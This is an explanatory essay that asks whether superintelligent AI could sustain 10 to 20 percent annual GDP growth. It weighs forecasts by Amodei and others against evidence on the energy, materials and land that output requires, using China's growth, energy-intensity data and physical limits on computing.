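# Could superintelligence drive 10 to 20 percent annual GDP growth? The limits set by energy, materials and land

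## The forecast of 10 to 20 percent growth and the physical argument against it

Economic growth is the annual increase in what an economy produces. In the countries with the most advanced technology, it has averaged about 2 percent a year per person since 1900. Several people who lead or work at AI companies expect AI to raise growth far above that. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested 10 to 20 percent a year. A common objection is that output requires energy, metals and land, that mines and power stations cannot multiply at that pace, and that no amount of intelligence can create copper from nothing.

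### Terms and arithmetic

The usual measure of output is gross domestic product (GDP), which the economist Anton Korinek defined on the podcast Clearer Thinking as the total value of the goods and services that an economy produces. Only final goods and services count, so the flour in a loaf of bread is not counted twice. Real GDP is the same total adjusted for price changes, and gross world product is the total for all countries. Statisticians cannot add haircuts to tonnes of steel, so they weight the change in each by what buyers spend on it. As the Stanford economist Phil Trammell said in an interview with the research group Epoch AI, "real GDP is not a quantity". It is not defined in tonnes or joules, so how tightly it depends on materials and energy is an empirical question.

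Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Full automation means that machines can do all the mental and physical work needed to produce goods. Superintelligence could arrive well before full automation if robots stay scarce or clumsy.

A quantity that grows at a yearly rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. At the rates in dispute, that gives:

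| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after 10 years | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years | 1.3 times | 2.4 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 times | 17 times |
| 15% | 5.0 years | 4.0 times | 66 times |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 times | 237 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times | 2,620 times |

People find it hard to grasp the difference between these rows intuitively. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) suggest deciding how much richer the world will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich, which sounds like a lot, takes only 4.7 percent growth a year. Growth of 16.6 percent a year, near the middle of Amodei's range, would make the world ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

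### Growth up to now

World output grew by about 0.1 percent a year over the seventeen centuries before 1700, according to an article quoted in Outside the Beltway's *A Bullish View of AI That's Not So Bullish*. The rate rose to 0.5 percent between 1700 and 1820, reached 1.9 percent by the end of the nineteenth century and averaged 2.8 percent in the twentieth. In September 2026 Moll and Imas put current growth at about 2 percent, with AI already in wide use.

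Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that this record supports two opposite extrapolations. Output per person in the leading economies has risen at a nearly constant rate for 150 years, which suggests similar growth until 2100. Growth in world output has accelerated over 10,000 years, and a simple curve fitted to that longer series reaches infinity in 2047. No one takes the infinity literally, but Davidson argues that because large accelerations have happened before, a short run of steady growth cannot rule out another. The older data are much poorer, and he gives them less weight for the near future.

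Several East Asian economies, including China, grew at about 10 percent a year for long periods in the late twentieth century. This was catch-up growth, in which a poorer country adopts methods and machines that richer ones already have. These countries could also import whatever they lacked from a world economy that was growing much more slowly. The world as a whole has no one to import from, so the physical demands of 10 percent growth are very different for the planet than for one country.

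### Who expects what

High growth forecasts mostly rest on a feedback loop between machines and output. In an ordinary economy, each extra machine adds less output than the last, because there are only so many people to run them. If machines can also do the people's work, this limit weakens, and output can be reinvested in more machines, which produce still more output. Davidson finds that a wide range of standard growth models predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour well enough. Moll and Imas, who doubt that explosive growth will happen soon, agree that nothing in standard theory keeps growth in single digits.

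Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described 20 percent annual growth in the developing world as a "dream scenario". Half would come from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the natural spread of new technology. He took East Asia's 10 percent growth as the precedent and said the scenario would not happen by default. *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, cited the earlier essay for a broader claim, that "a 10–20% sustained annual GDP growth rate may be possible", without naming a country or giving dates. The AI he has in mind is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed and runs in millions of copies. It has no body but can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and he acknowledges that the response time of the physical world may limit what it can do.

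His spoken versions of the forecast vary. He told the podcaster Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that "we may get 10-20% per year growth in the economy" but not 300 percent. He also worried that growth might reach 50 percent in Silicon Valley and places connected to it while the rest of the world hardly sped up. At Davos, according to Chiang's notes on the interview in *Read With Me*, he thought 5 to 10 percent growth was possible alongside 10 percent unemployment. Moll and Imas cite him for 10 to 15 percent. These figures are best read as loose claims about what powerful AI could make possible.

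Other forecasts are higher. Moll and Imas quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30 percent a year and beyond in the coming decade. They also quote the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, a remark Elon Musk endorsed. Moll and Imas interpret it as growth of 100 percent a year. Davidson reports that his colleague Ajeya Cotra defined "transformative AI" as AI that drives world growth to roughly 20 to 30 percent a year, and gave it about a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2050. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that, after working with its own simulation model, the group came to think explosive growth was possible in more scenarios than it had expected.

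Davidson defines "explosive growth" as growth in gross world product of more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the present rate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* notes that a later review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu uses the same threshold. Growth of 10 to 20 percent would be roughly three to seven times the present world rate. A bottleneck that rules out 30 percent may still allow 10, so arguments against explosive growth do not automatically apply to the lower range.

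The most detailed published numbers are Anthropic's. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* presents three scenarios for the United States, with output in 2030 at 2025 prices:

| Scenario | US GDP in 2030 | Gain over an economy without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | 1.6% |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | 8.3% |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | 32.4% |

Only the extreme scenario reaches double digits, with growth rising to 15 percent a year by 2030. (Anthropic gives the doubling time at that rate as 4.5 years; with annual compounding, it is 5.0.) Average growth over the period is lower, since going from about $30 trillion today to $44 trillion in four or five years takes 8 to 10 percent a year. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the $44 trillion figure "very outlandish" when he cited it at the IMF and World Bank meetings in October 2026. The News International's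 *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026) reported it as a forecast that output could nearly double. The increase is just under 50 percent, and *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the scenarios, assigns no probability to any of them.

In that model, AI takes over only cognitive tasks, and robots do not improve rapidly. Production uses labour and a single kind of capital, which becomes more expensive as the economy demands more of it. Energy, minerals and land are not separate inputs, so the 15 percent figure is not evidence that enough of them would be available. The model does include one physical limit, because research still depends on physical tasks that AI does not perform. Automating research therefore adds well under one percent to labour productivity by 2030.

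Most economists expect much less. Korinek and colleagues place their modest scenario slightly above MIT economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate and near those of the OECD. Their substantial scenario corresponds to the forecasts that banks and consultancies issued in 2023, including one of roughly 1.5 extra percentage points of labour productivity growth a year. Moll and Imas consider 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033.

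Davidson also looked at an older survey of experts on growth to 2100. All of them thought it 90 percent likely that growth per person would average less than 5 percent a year, and their mean estimate was 2.1 percent. The organisers had shown them twentieth-century growth rates and told them nothing about advanced AI, so we can infer little from their answers about what they would expect if machines could do most work. More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute found that about 80 percent of each group it asked expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much like that of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026).

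### The argument in premises

Economists who doubt double-digit growth have many reasons, and Moll and Imas mention scarce physical inputs as only one obstacle on a long list. The physical objection is more ambitious. It is meant to hold even if everything else goes the optimists' way: the AI works, firms adopt it, and someone buys the output. Set out in full, it runs:

1. Output needs physical inputs (energy, materials, land) in near proportion, so doubling real GDP takes close to twice as much of them.
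2. The supply of those inputs cannot grow by 10 to 20 percent a year.
3. Better ideas, including a superintelligence's, cannot cut the inputs per unit of output fast enough to make up the difference.
4. Therefore output cannot grow by 10 to 20 percent a year.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. How they fit together is easier to see with a little algebra. Call the amount of an input per unit of real GDP its intensity. Output then equals the input divided by its intensity, and the growth rates obey

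1 + g = (1 + r) / (1 − d)

where g is the growth of output, r the growth of the input and d the fraction by which intensity falls each year. Suppose, purely as an example, that the world's energy supply can grow by 3 percent a year. Growth of 10 percent then requires energy intensity to fall by 6.4 percent every year, and growth of 20 percent requires a fall of 14.2 percent. If supply can grow by 8 percent instead, the required falls shrink to 1.8 and 10 percent.

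Premises 2 and 3 therefore have to be judged together. The objector has to show that growth in energy supply and improvements in efficiency, combined, would be too small to support the forecast. Showing that energy supply cannot grow by 15 percent a year is not enough, and neither is showing that efficiency improves slowly. A defender of the forecast can likewise answer the objection by showing that moderate improvements in both would be enough.

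The main question differs by input. The Earth's surface does not grow, so premise 2 is true for land, and the argument depends on how much land extra output needs. For energy, the dispute is mostly over how fast supply can expand. Metals raise both questions, as well as whether one material can replace another. One input is enough to sustain the objection, provided that it is essential and irreplaceable. If copper alone met all three premises, the forecast would fail even with abundant energy.

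### A ceiling or a speed limit

People who make this argument often mean one of two things, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

Some people who make the physical argument mean that the planet is finite. It receives a fixed flow of sunlight, holds a fixed stock of each element and has a fixed surface, so physical production must stop growing somewhere. This argument concerns the economy's eventual size, and it applies to slow growth as well as fast. Growth of 3 percent a year for a thousand years would multiply output almost seven trillion times. The forecast's feasibility depends on how high the ceiling is. If it is ten times present output, growth of 10 percent a year reaches it in about 24 years and growth of 20 percent in under 13. If it is a hundred times present output, the same rates take about 48 and 25 years. The ceiling would rule out a decade of 10 percent growth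 only if it were below about 2.6 times present output. Amodei does not say how many years he means by "sustained", and whether growth would reach the ceiling in that time depends heavily on whether he means ten or fifty.

The other claim concerns pace. However much energy and ore the planet could eventually yield, people or machines first have to build the mines, smelters, power stations and factories, which takes time and uses some of the output of existing industry. The world now uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (TW), or 20 trillion watts. If premise 1 holds exactly and output grows by 15 percent a year, the world would have to add 3 TW of new supply in the first year, on top of replacing whatever wears out. In the tenth year it would have to add more than 10 TW, over half of what it uses today.

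## How much energy and material economic growth has used

In an interview that the Foundation for American Innovation quotes, the historian Ian Morris says the world lacks the resources "of the kind that we are currently using" to produce 30 times today's GDP. He may well be right, and he expects the economy to change profoundly before it gets that far. Premise 1 rests on the same idea but makes a stronger claim, that doubling real GDP takes close to twice the energy and materials. We can test that claim against half a century of reasonably good data.

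### Energy and materials per dollar

The world used 655 exajoules of energy in 2025, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures reported in Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026). An exajoule is a billion billion joules, so this is an average rate of 20.8 TW. World output was roughly $117 trillion, so energy intensity was about 5.6 megajoules, or 1.6 kilowatt-hours, per dollar.

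The UN Environment Programme estimates that people now extract a little over 100 billion tonnes of materials a year, more than three times as much as in 1970. Material intensity is therefore just under a kilogram per dollar of GDP. Nearly half of the material is sand, gravel and other non-metallic minerals, and much of the rest is crops, wood and fossil fuels. Metal ores make up only about a tenth, so the total is a poor guide to whether the world could run short of copper.

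Economists call it relative decoupling when GDP grows faster than resource use, and absolute decoupling when GDP grows while resource use falls. The world has achieved only relative decoupling. Since 1970, material extraction has grown by about 2.3 percent a year and GDP by about 3 percent, so material use per unit of GDP has fallen by less than 1 percent a year. The gap is wider for energy. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports that energy demand rose by 1.3 percent in 2025, while the world economy grew by more than 3 percent.

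Over longer periods, world energy intensity has fallen by 1 to 2 percent a year. *Energy Efficiency*, a chapter in Tracking SDG7's joint review of progress on the UN's energy goals, gives 1.2 percent a year for 1990 to 2010. Kizhakedath (2026), in *Global Energy Efficiency Improves 1.8% in 2025, India Leads at 4%*, reports IEA figures of about 2 percent a year for 2010 to 2019 and 1.3 percent since. The IEA's *Energy Efficiency 2025* (2025) estimated 1.8 percent for 2025, after about 1 percent in 2024. At the COP28 climate summit, governments set a goal of 4 percent a year by 2030, more than double the 2025 estimate. An energy crisis has since disrupted demand (IEA, *Energy crisis disrupts global demand trends in 2026, underscoring benefits of efficiency*, 2026), so 2025 is the last year that is easy to compare with earlier ones.

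Energy use per unit of output has recently fallen more slowly in industry than in the economy as a whole. Between 2019 and 2024, according to Kizhakedath, industrial output grew by 2.2 percent a year and industrial energy use by about 2 percent, which is close to the proportionality that premise 1 assumes. Electricity use has also kept pace with output. It grew by nearly 3 percent in 2025, and the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts growth of 3.6 percent in 2026 and 3.8 percent in 2027. Electricity use per dollar of output is therefore hardly falling and may soon rise. An economy of data centres and robots would run mainly on electricity, so electricity intensity may be a better guide to its needs than total energy intensity, which has fallen faster.

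Part of the fall in total energy intensity also comes from the way statisticians count energy. They record coal by the heat it releases and solar power by the electricity it delivers. A coal power station turns perhaps 40 percent of that heat into electricity, so replacing it with solar panels cuts recorded energy use by more than half, even if customers receive the same amount of electricity. The switch does save fuel, but an economy can't repeat the saving once it has replaced its coal plants.

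### Energy use and income across countries

If premise 1 held exactly, a country twice as rich as another would use twice as much energy per person. Csereklyei, Rubio-Varas and Stern (2016), in *Energy and Economic Growth*, checked this for 99 countries between 1971 and 2010. They adjusted incomes for local prices and counted firewood and other traditional fuels, because leaving these fuels out greatly understates energy use in the poorest countries. They found an elasticity of about 0.7, meaning that energy use per person is about 0.7 percent higher where income per person is 1 percent higher. At that elasticity, a country with twice the income per person uses about 1.6 times as much energy per person, and a country with ten times the income uses about five times as much.

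The elasticity barely changed, from 0.69 in 1971 to 0.72 in 2010, and it never rose above 0.74 in the years tested. The curve also did not shift downwards, as it would have if technology had made every country more efficient over time. Countries reduced their energy intensity by becoming richer. Intensity tended to rise slightly where growth was zero and to fall faster where growth was faster. Efficiency gains that accompany growth should therefore speed up in a boom, which helps the forecast a little. If the elasticity of 0.7 held at 15 percent growth, energy intensity would fall by about 4 percent a year instead of the usual 1 or 2 percent.

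Other ways of measuring the link give lower numbers. For the 99 countries combined, income per person doubled between 1971 and 2010, while energy use per person rose by only about a third. Rich countries used most of the energy at the start, and their energy use grew slowly. Csereklyei and colleagues applied another team's statistical method to their own data and got elasticities of 0.48 for members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 0.40 for the rest. Energy use per person in the United Kingdom stayed flat throughout the period, but the same researchers found too few such cases to change the general pattern. In contrast, some older studies of developing countries, which left out traditional fuels, found elasticities above 1.

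These estimates don't show whether producing more requires more energy or whether richer people simply buy more of it. An aluminium smelter cannot run without power, but the economy could keep producing if richer families did not buy and heat bigger houses. Researchers have tried to separate the two effects with Granger causality tests, which check whether past values of one series help to predict another. *A systematic review of the evidence on decoupling of GDP, resource use* (Haberl, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2020) found the results inconclusive, because the direction of causation changes with the region, period and method. Csereklyei and colleagues cite a statistical synthesis whose only robust result was that income drives energy use, once researchers control for energy prices. The elasticity of 0.7 therefore probably overstates how much energy production requires. Production still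 needs some energy, and the tests cannot determine the minimum.

### Materials and useful work

Haberl and colleagues reviewed research on materials and greenhouse gas emissions as well as energy. They searched two large databases for work published between 1972 and June 2019, asked experts for additions, and narrowed 11,609 references to 835 articles and book chapters. They found that relative decoupling was common for materials and greenhouse gas emissions, but absolute decoupling over long periods was rare. Some industrialised countries had recently cut their carbon dioxide emissions while their economies grew, but a country can cut emissions by changing fuels without using less energy.

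The best evidence for premise 1 comes from material use. World material use grew more slowly than GDP for a time after the 1970s, but from 2000 it accelerated and grew about as fast as GDP. Individual countries almost never reduced their material use in absolute terms unless their economies were growing very slowly or in recession. During rapid industrialisation, material use often grew as fast as GDP or faster.

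National figures can also make a country's growth look less resource-intensive than it is if the country imports its steel instead of making it. In one of the studies that Haberl and colleagues reviewed, Moreau and co-authors attributed the European Union's apparent decoupling between 1990 and 2014 largely to moving energy-intensive activities abroad. World totals don't have this problem, which is one reason to give them more weight than the successes of single countries.

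The review also contains a more fundamental version of premise 1. Its supporters measure exergy, the maximum amount of mechanical work that a quantity of energy can perform. A kilowatt-hour of electricity has one kilowatt-hour of exergy, whereas a kilowatt-hour of heat at 80°C in surroundings of 20°C has only 0.17. Useful exergy is what reaches the final task after losses in power stations, engines and boilers. Haberl and colleagues report that GDP has often decoupled from the energy in fuel, but that studies found no significant long-run decoupling from useful exergy. On this account, economies get more output from a tonne of coal mainly because they waste less of it. Waste cannot fall below zero, and these efficiency gains have slowed since the 1970s, so this decoupling must eventually end.

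Individual studies vary more than that summary suggests. In the four countries that Warr and co-authors followed through the twentieth century, useful work per unit of GDP rose during industrialisation, then began to fall in the 1970s. In a separate study of the United Kingdom, it fell from 1960. Proportionality therefore fits industrialising countries better than industrialised ones. An economy that doubles its stock of factories, power stations and robots every few years would look more like an industrialising country, which counts against the forecast.

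### What 15 percent growth would require

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, complain that people who invoke physical limits rarely work out how much growth those limits would allow. For energy, this depends on how fast supply grows and how fast energy intensity falls. Suppose supply could grow by only 3 percent a year, which is more than twice its rate in 2025. GDP could then grow by 4.4 percent a year if intensity fell by 1.3 percent a year, and by 5.1 percent if intensity fell by 2 percent. Even if the world met its COP28 goal for energy efficiency, GDP could grow by only 7.3 percent. A 3 percent limit on the growth of energy supply would therefore rule out GDP growth of 10 to 20 percent unless efficiency improved at an unprecedented rate.

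For GDP to grow 15 percent a year while energy use grows 3 percent, energy intensity would have to fall by 1 − 1.03/1.15, or 10.4 percent, every year. That is five to eight times the rate of recent years. After a decade, a dollar of output would take a third of the energy it takes now. According to the IEA's *State of Energy Policy 2026* (2026), energy intensity has improved by about 30 percent over the past 25 years, or 1.4 percent a year. At that pace, a fall of two thirds would take 78 years. Among the 99 countries in Csereklyei and colleagues' data, the fastest average fall between 1971 and 2010 was 3.9 percent a year.

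Past rates are not a physical maximum. For most of this period energy supply grew roughly as fast as buyers wanted, so firms had limited reason to economise. If energy became scarce in a boom, its price would rise and firms would try harder to save it. GDP might also shift towards higher-quality or digital goods that need little energy. But 10.4 percent a year is so far beyond past experience that anyone who relies on it needs to explain specifically how it would happen.

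The more natural route is for energy supply to grow too. The table shows how much it would have to grow for the forecast to hold under different assumptions about energy intensity.

| Energy intensity | Energy growth for 10% GDP growth | For 15% | For 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, as premise 1 assumes | 10.0% | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| Falls 1.3% a year, as since 2019 | 8.6% | 13.5% | 18.4% |
| Falls 2% a year, as in 2010–2019 | 7.8% | 12.7% | 17.6% |
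| Falls 4% a year, the COP28 goal | 5.6% | 10.4% | 15.2% |
| Follows an elasticity of 0.7 (constant population) | 6.9% | 10.3% | 13.6% |

At these growth rates, the usual fall in energy intensity takes only one to two and a half percentage points off the required growth in energy use. The elasticity of 0.7 lowers it more. After ten years of 15 percent GDP growth, the world would use about 55 TW with that elasticity and 84 TW if energy use grew in proportion to GDP, compared with about 21 TW today.

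Premise 1 is too strong as a general law, but relaxing it to fit the historical data is not enough on its own to support the forecast. Energy supply would still have to grow by roughly 7 to 14 percent a year for GDP to grow by 10 to 15 percent, and by more for 20 percent. How quickly the world could build that much supply depends on construction and energy technology, but one very large country has already come close to those growth rates.

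### China's three decades of 10 percent growth

China's official statistics give the following figures. Energy is in tonnes of coal equivalent, the amount of coal that would release the same heat.

| | 1980 | 2000 | 2010 | Growth per year, 1980–2000 | Growth per year, 2000–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP (1980 = 1) | 1 | 6.6 | 17.8 | 9.9% | 10.5% |
| Energy use (million tonnes) | 603 | 1,470 | 3,606 | 4.6% | 9.4% |
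| Electricity generated (TWh) | 301 | 1,356 | 4,207 | 7.8% | 12.0% |
| Crude steel (million tonnes) | 37.1 | 128.5 | 637 | 6.4% | 17.4% |
| Cement (million tonnes) | 80 | 597 | 1,880 | 10.6% | 12.2% |

China's GDP grew at nearly the same rate before and after 2000, but its energy use grew much faster after 2000. Until then, energy use grew less than half as fast as GDP, and energy intensity fell by about 4.8 percent a year. China began the period with a planned economy that used fuel very wastefully, so it could save a great deal. Csereklyei and colleagues found that, across their whole sample, countries that start with high energy intensity tend to reduce it faster. After 2000, China built cities, railways and heavy industry on an enormous scale. Steel and cement production grew faster than GDP, and energy intensity fell by only about 1 percent a year.

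A boom in machines and factories would more likely resemble the later decade, which was similar to earlier cases in the region. In a study included in the review by Haberl and colleagues, Kim estimated the elasticity of energy use with respect to GDP from 1960 to 1980 at 1.07 in China, 1.01 in Japan and 0.96 in South Korea. Premise 1 has therefore been close to true during fast industrial growth. But China's energy supply grew by more than 9 percent a year in that later decade, which is a serious problem for premise 2. Steel, cement and electricity each grew by between 9 and 11 percent a year over the full thirty years. A large country can evidently increase its physical inputs by about 10 percent a year, the lower end of the forecast range, for decades.

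Many economists suspect that the official figures overstate China's GDP growth. If they do, physical inputs grew even faster relative to output than those figures suggest, which would strengthen the case for premise 1. The evidence that supply can grow quickly would be unaffected, because it is based on tonnes and kilowatt-hours, which are easier to count than real GDP.

China's boom was catch-up growth, which makes it a weaker precedent for world GDP growth. This matters less for energy and material supply, because the world could also double its electricity supply by copying existing designs, although people or machines would still have to do the building.

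A bigger difference is that China could rely on imports. Its iron ore imports rose from about 70 million tonnes in 2000 to almost 620 million in 2010, and most of the ore came from countries whose own steel industries were hardly growing. China produced less than 4 percent of world GDP in 2000, at market exchange rates, and could draw on mines that served everyone else. World steel output rose by only about 5.4 percent a year over that decade. If all countries had tried to expand at China's rate, the ore exporters would have had to open mines several times as fast.

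But trade cannot explain the growth in cement and electricity. China made nearly all of its cement from domestic limestone, and its power stations ran mostly on domestic coal. By 2010 China was making more than half of the world's cement and over 40 percent of its steel, so it had long stopped being a small buyer of these materials in a large market.

Between 2000 and 2010, China added about 2 TW to its energy use. If energy use rises 0.7 percent for every 1 percent of GDP growth, world GDP growth of 15 percent would require adding about that much in the first year. This comparison overstates the difficulty, because the world's industry today is many times larger than China's was in 2000 and can build correspondingly more. Percentage growth is a fairer comparison, and by that measure the world would have to expand its energy supply slightly faster than China did.

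Growth in China's energy demand has since slowed, to 1.7 percent in 2025. The IEA attributes the slowdown to renewables and better efficiency, and estimates that energy intensity fell by more than 3 percent. The closest the world economy has come to Amodei's range was the boom from 1950 to 1973, when output grew by about 5 percent a year, half the low end of that range. Haberl and colleagues found that few researchers have studied material use in those years, because most of the data begin in 1970.

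## Whether GDP can grow without more physical output

World GDP has grown faster than energy and material use, but not by nearly enough for GDP to grow at double-digit rates while those inputs grow slowly. How much this gap could widen depends partly on what GDP measures. In principle, GDP can grow without any increase in material use, and physical output can also multiply while GDP grows slowly.

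### How GDP combines different kinds of output

Real GDP growth is an average of the growth rates of everything the economy produces, as Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, explains. Each product counts in proportion to its share of spending:

g = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ

A product's contribution to GDP growth is its share of spending multiplied by its growth rate. If haircuts take 1 percent of spending and their number rises by 10 percent, they add 0.1 percentage points to GDP growth.

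Statisticians update the shares every year, a method known as chain-weighting, because fixed prices give absurd results over long periods. In a comment on Trammell's post, Jess Riedel gives the example of the transistor, which cost about $1,000 in 1949. Factories now make nearly 10²¹ transistors a year, which at the 1949 price would be worth about $10²⁴, billions of times world output. With chain-weighting, each extra transistor counts for less as its price falls.

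### Value without more matter

GDP rises when people pay for something better, as well as when they buy more of the same thing. If this year's laptop is twice as fast as last year's and costs the same, statisticians try to record the improvement as extra output, even if both contain the same amount of metal. A new drug or a better film can add value with hardly any extra material, and a second copy of a computer program costs almost nothing to make.

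Rich countries already spend much of their income on services. According to *The Interpersonal Economy*, US consumer spending on goods fell from 40 percent of GDP in 1950 to 25 percent just before Covid-19, while spending on services rose from 25 to 45 percent. Americans still bought a larger quantity of goods with that smaller share, because farms and factories became so productive that goods got cheaper relative to services.

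If physical output grows slowly, output that uses less energy and material would have to grow very fast to make up for it. Suppose that 30 percent of spending goes on goods and services that need energy and materials in fixed proportion, and that production of these can grow by only 3 percent a year. For GDP to grow by 15 percent a year, production of everything else would have to grow by 20 percent. Even for 10 percent GDP growth, it would have to grow by 13 percent.

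In many services, the customer is paying for another person's time, and the number of human hours hardly grows. People cannot supply 20 percent more concerts or conversations every year, though these may get better or more expensive. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector and expects it to take a growing share of spending as AI makes other things cheap.

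AI could multiply software, designs, entertainment and machine-made advice much faster, but these add to GDP only to the extent that people pay for them. If competition drives the price of excellent medical advice close to zero, its weight in GDP also falls close to zero, even if the advice saves many lives. Moll and Imas warn that GDP may not fully capture the benefits of AI.

### Murphy's argument about cheap energy

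The physicist Tom Murphy argues in *Limits to economic growth* (2022) that economic growth must end soon after physical growth does. He imagines that resource use permanently stops growing when half of economic activity depends on it. The economy keeps growing by 2.3 percent a year, or tenfold per century, entirely through activities that need few resources, such as counselling and gambling. The resource-dependent part then makes up 5 percent of the economy after 100 years and 0.5 percent after 200 years.

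Food, energy and materials would then cost almost nothing relative to income, although everyone would need them and no one could increase the supply. Murphy finds this absurd, because one person could afford to buy the whole supply and then raise the price. He concludes that the physical share of GDP must stop falling, and that GDP growth must then stop too. In his illustration the share never falls below 25 percent, so the economy can grow to only twice its size after physical growth ends. At 15 percent growth, that would take five years. Murphy also describes a fall from 50 to 5 percent over a century, which would take less than 17 years at the same growth rate.

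Murphy's *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist* reconstructs a dinner conversation with an economics professor and applies the argument to energy alone. Spending on energy is roughly 10 percent of GDP. The professor first says that this share could fall without limit, then accepts a floor of 1 percent. Murphy replies that once the share reaches that floor, any further growth in GDP must raise energy prices in proportion, which is only inflation.

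Real output can still grow when one price rises faster than the others. If energy use stays constant, energy always takes 1 percent of spending, and all other output grows by 15 percent a year, then real GDP grows by 0.99 × 15 + 0.01 × 0, or 14.85 percent a year. The price of energy rises relative to other prices, so the owners of energy get richer along with everyone else.

Energy's share of GDP can also fall without its price falling. If GDP grows tenfold and the same amount of energy takes 1 percent of it instead of 10, the inflation-adjusted price of energy has not changed. The world would still pay about $12 trillion a year for it in today's money. Anyone who tried to buy the entire supply would need that much every year, and would drive up the price long before buying it all.

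Growth would stop only if the other 99 percent of the economy could no longer produce more value from the same energy. This depends on technology and on what people value. Murphy makes a persuasive case for expecting much less than a tenfold improvement in energy efficiency in most applications. Electric motors are already 80 to 90 percent efficient, and LEDs are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light. A threefold gain across the whole economy would allow 15 percent annual growth at constant energy use for just under eight years.

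There is less agreement about how much value people could get from the same physical inputs. The professor imagines a dessert, 400 years from now, that uses no more energy or ingredients than today's but is so good that people line the streets for it. The example doesn't impress Murphy, but he later concedes that a better life from the same resources would be a form of economic growth. He doubts that such growth could continue at 2 percent a year for thousands of years. A rate of 10 to 20 percent would be five to ten times as fast, though for a much shorter time.

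His argument also applies only after energy use has stopped growing, so it concerns the economy's eventual size and not how fast the economy reaches that size.

### The energy cost of computing

The professor also suggests that people could live in virtual mansions and spend weekends in Paris without leaving their chairs. Murphy answers that computers need power too. His university's supercomputer used about 5 megawatts, 50,000 times as much as a human body. The economist Carsten Herrmann-Pillath develops this point in *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth*, and concludes that AI cannot cause explosive growth because thermodynamic constraints will tighten too quickly.

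The argument starts from the physicist Rolf Landauer's result that erasing one bit of information releases heat of at least kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. AI systems erase enormous numbers of bits, so producing knowledge with them always uses energy.

Today's computers use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 700 watts, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. Even if each operation erases a thousand bits, that is more than 200,000 times the minimum. Engineers could double the chip's efficiency almost 18 times before reaching that limit. If computing grew in step with GDP at 15 percent a year, those gains could keep its power use from rising for 88 years, or for about 18 years if computing doubled every year.

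Herrmann-Pillath himself calls the simple argument about erasure "no longer critical". He relies on more recent physics, which he thinks shows that real computers cannot reach the minimum even in theory. He also has a "hunch" that large language models are especially wasteful. He may be right about both. If chips could get no closer than 100 times the minimum, about 11 doublings would remain. But he does not estimate how close they can get or how much economic output a joule of computing could yield, and his conclusion depends on both.

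His other arguments do not fill this gap. He suspects that no computer could calculate the most efficient design for AI, but engineers only need a better design than the last one. He also expects a rebound effect, in which efficient computing becomes so cheap that people use more energy on it overall. This is plausible and would raise energy demand, but it gives no reason to expect low growth, because the extra computing would presumably produce something that people want. A shortage of electricity for data centres could slow AI within a few years, but it would have nothing to do with Landauer's minimum.

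### More goods without much more GDP

Suppose that robots make goods that account for 20 percent of spending. Their output grows by 60 percent a year and everything else grows by 2 percent. GDP then grows by 13.6 percent, well within Amodei's range. If the goods become so cheap that people spend a smaller share of their money on them, the same physical boom adds less to GDP:

| Share of spending on robot-made goods | Their contribution to growth | Contribution of everything else | GDP growth |
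|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.0 points | 1.6 points | 13.6% |
| 10% | 6.0 points | 1.8 points | 7.8% |
| 5% | 3.0 points | 1.9 points | 4.9% |

Factories in the last row are still increasing their output by 60 percent a year, which would multiply it 110 times in a decade.

Whether and how quickly the goods' share falls depends on how buyers respond to lower prices. If the goods' relative price halves each time their relative quantity doubles, their share stays at 20 percent. If the price has to fall by three quarters before people will buy twice as much, the share drops to 10 percent in under two years and to 5 percent in about three and a half. If people keep finding new uses for the goods, the share could rise, and GDP growth would speed up.

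Spending tends to shift towards slow-growing sectors, which is part of what economists call cost disease, after work by William Baumol. A string quartet takes as many players and as much time to perform as it did in 1800. The players' pay has to keep up with pay in industries where machines have raised output per worker, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Aghion, Jones and Jones apply the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They write that growth may depend more on "what is essential and yet hard to improve" than on what the economy does well.

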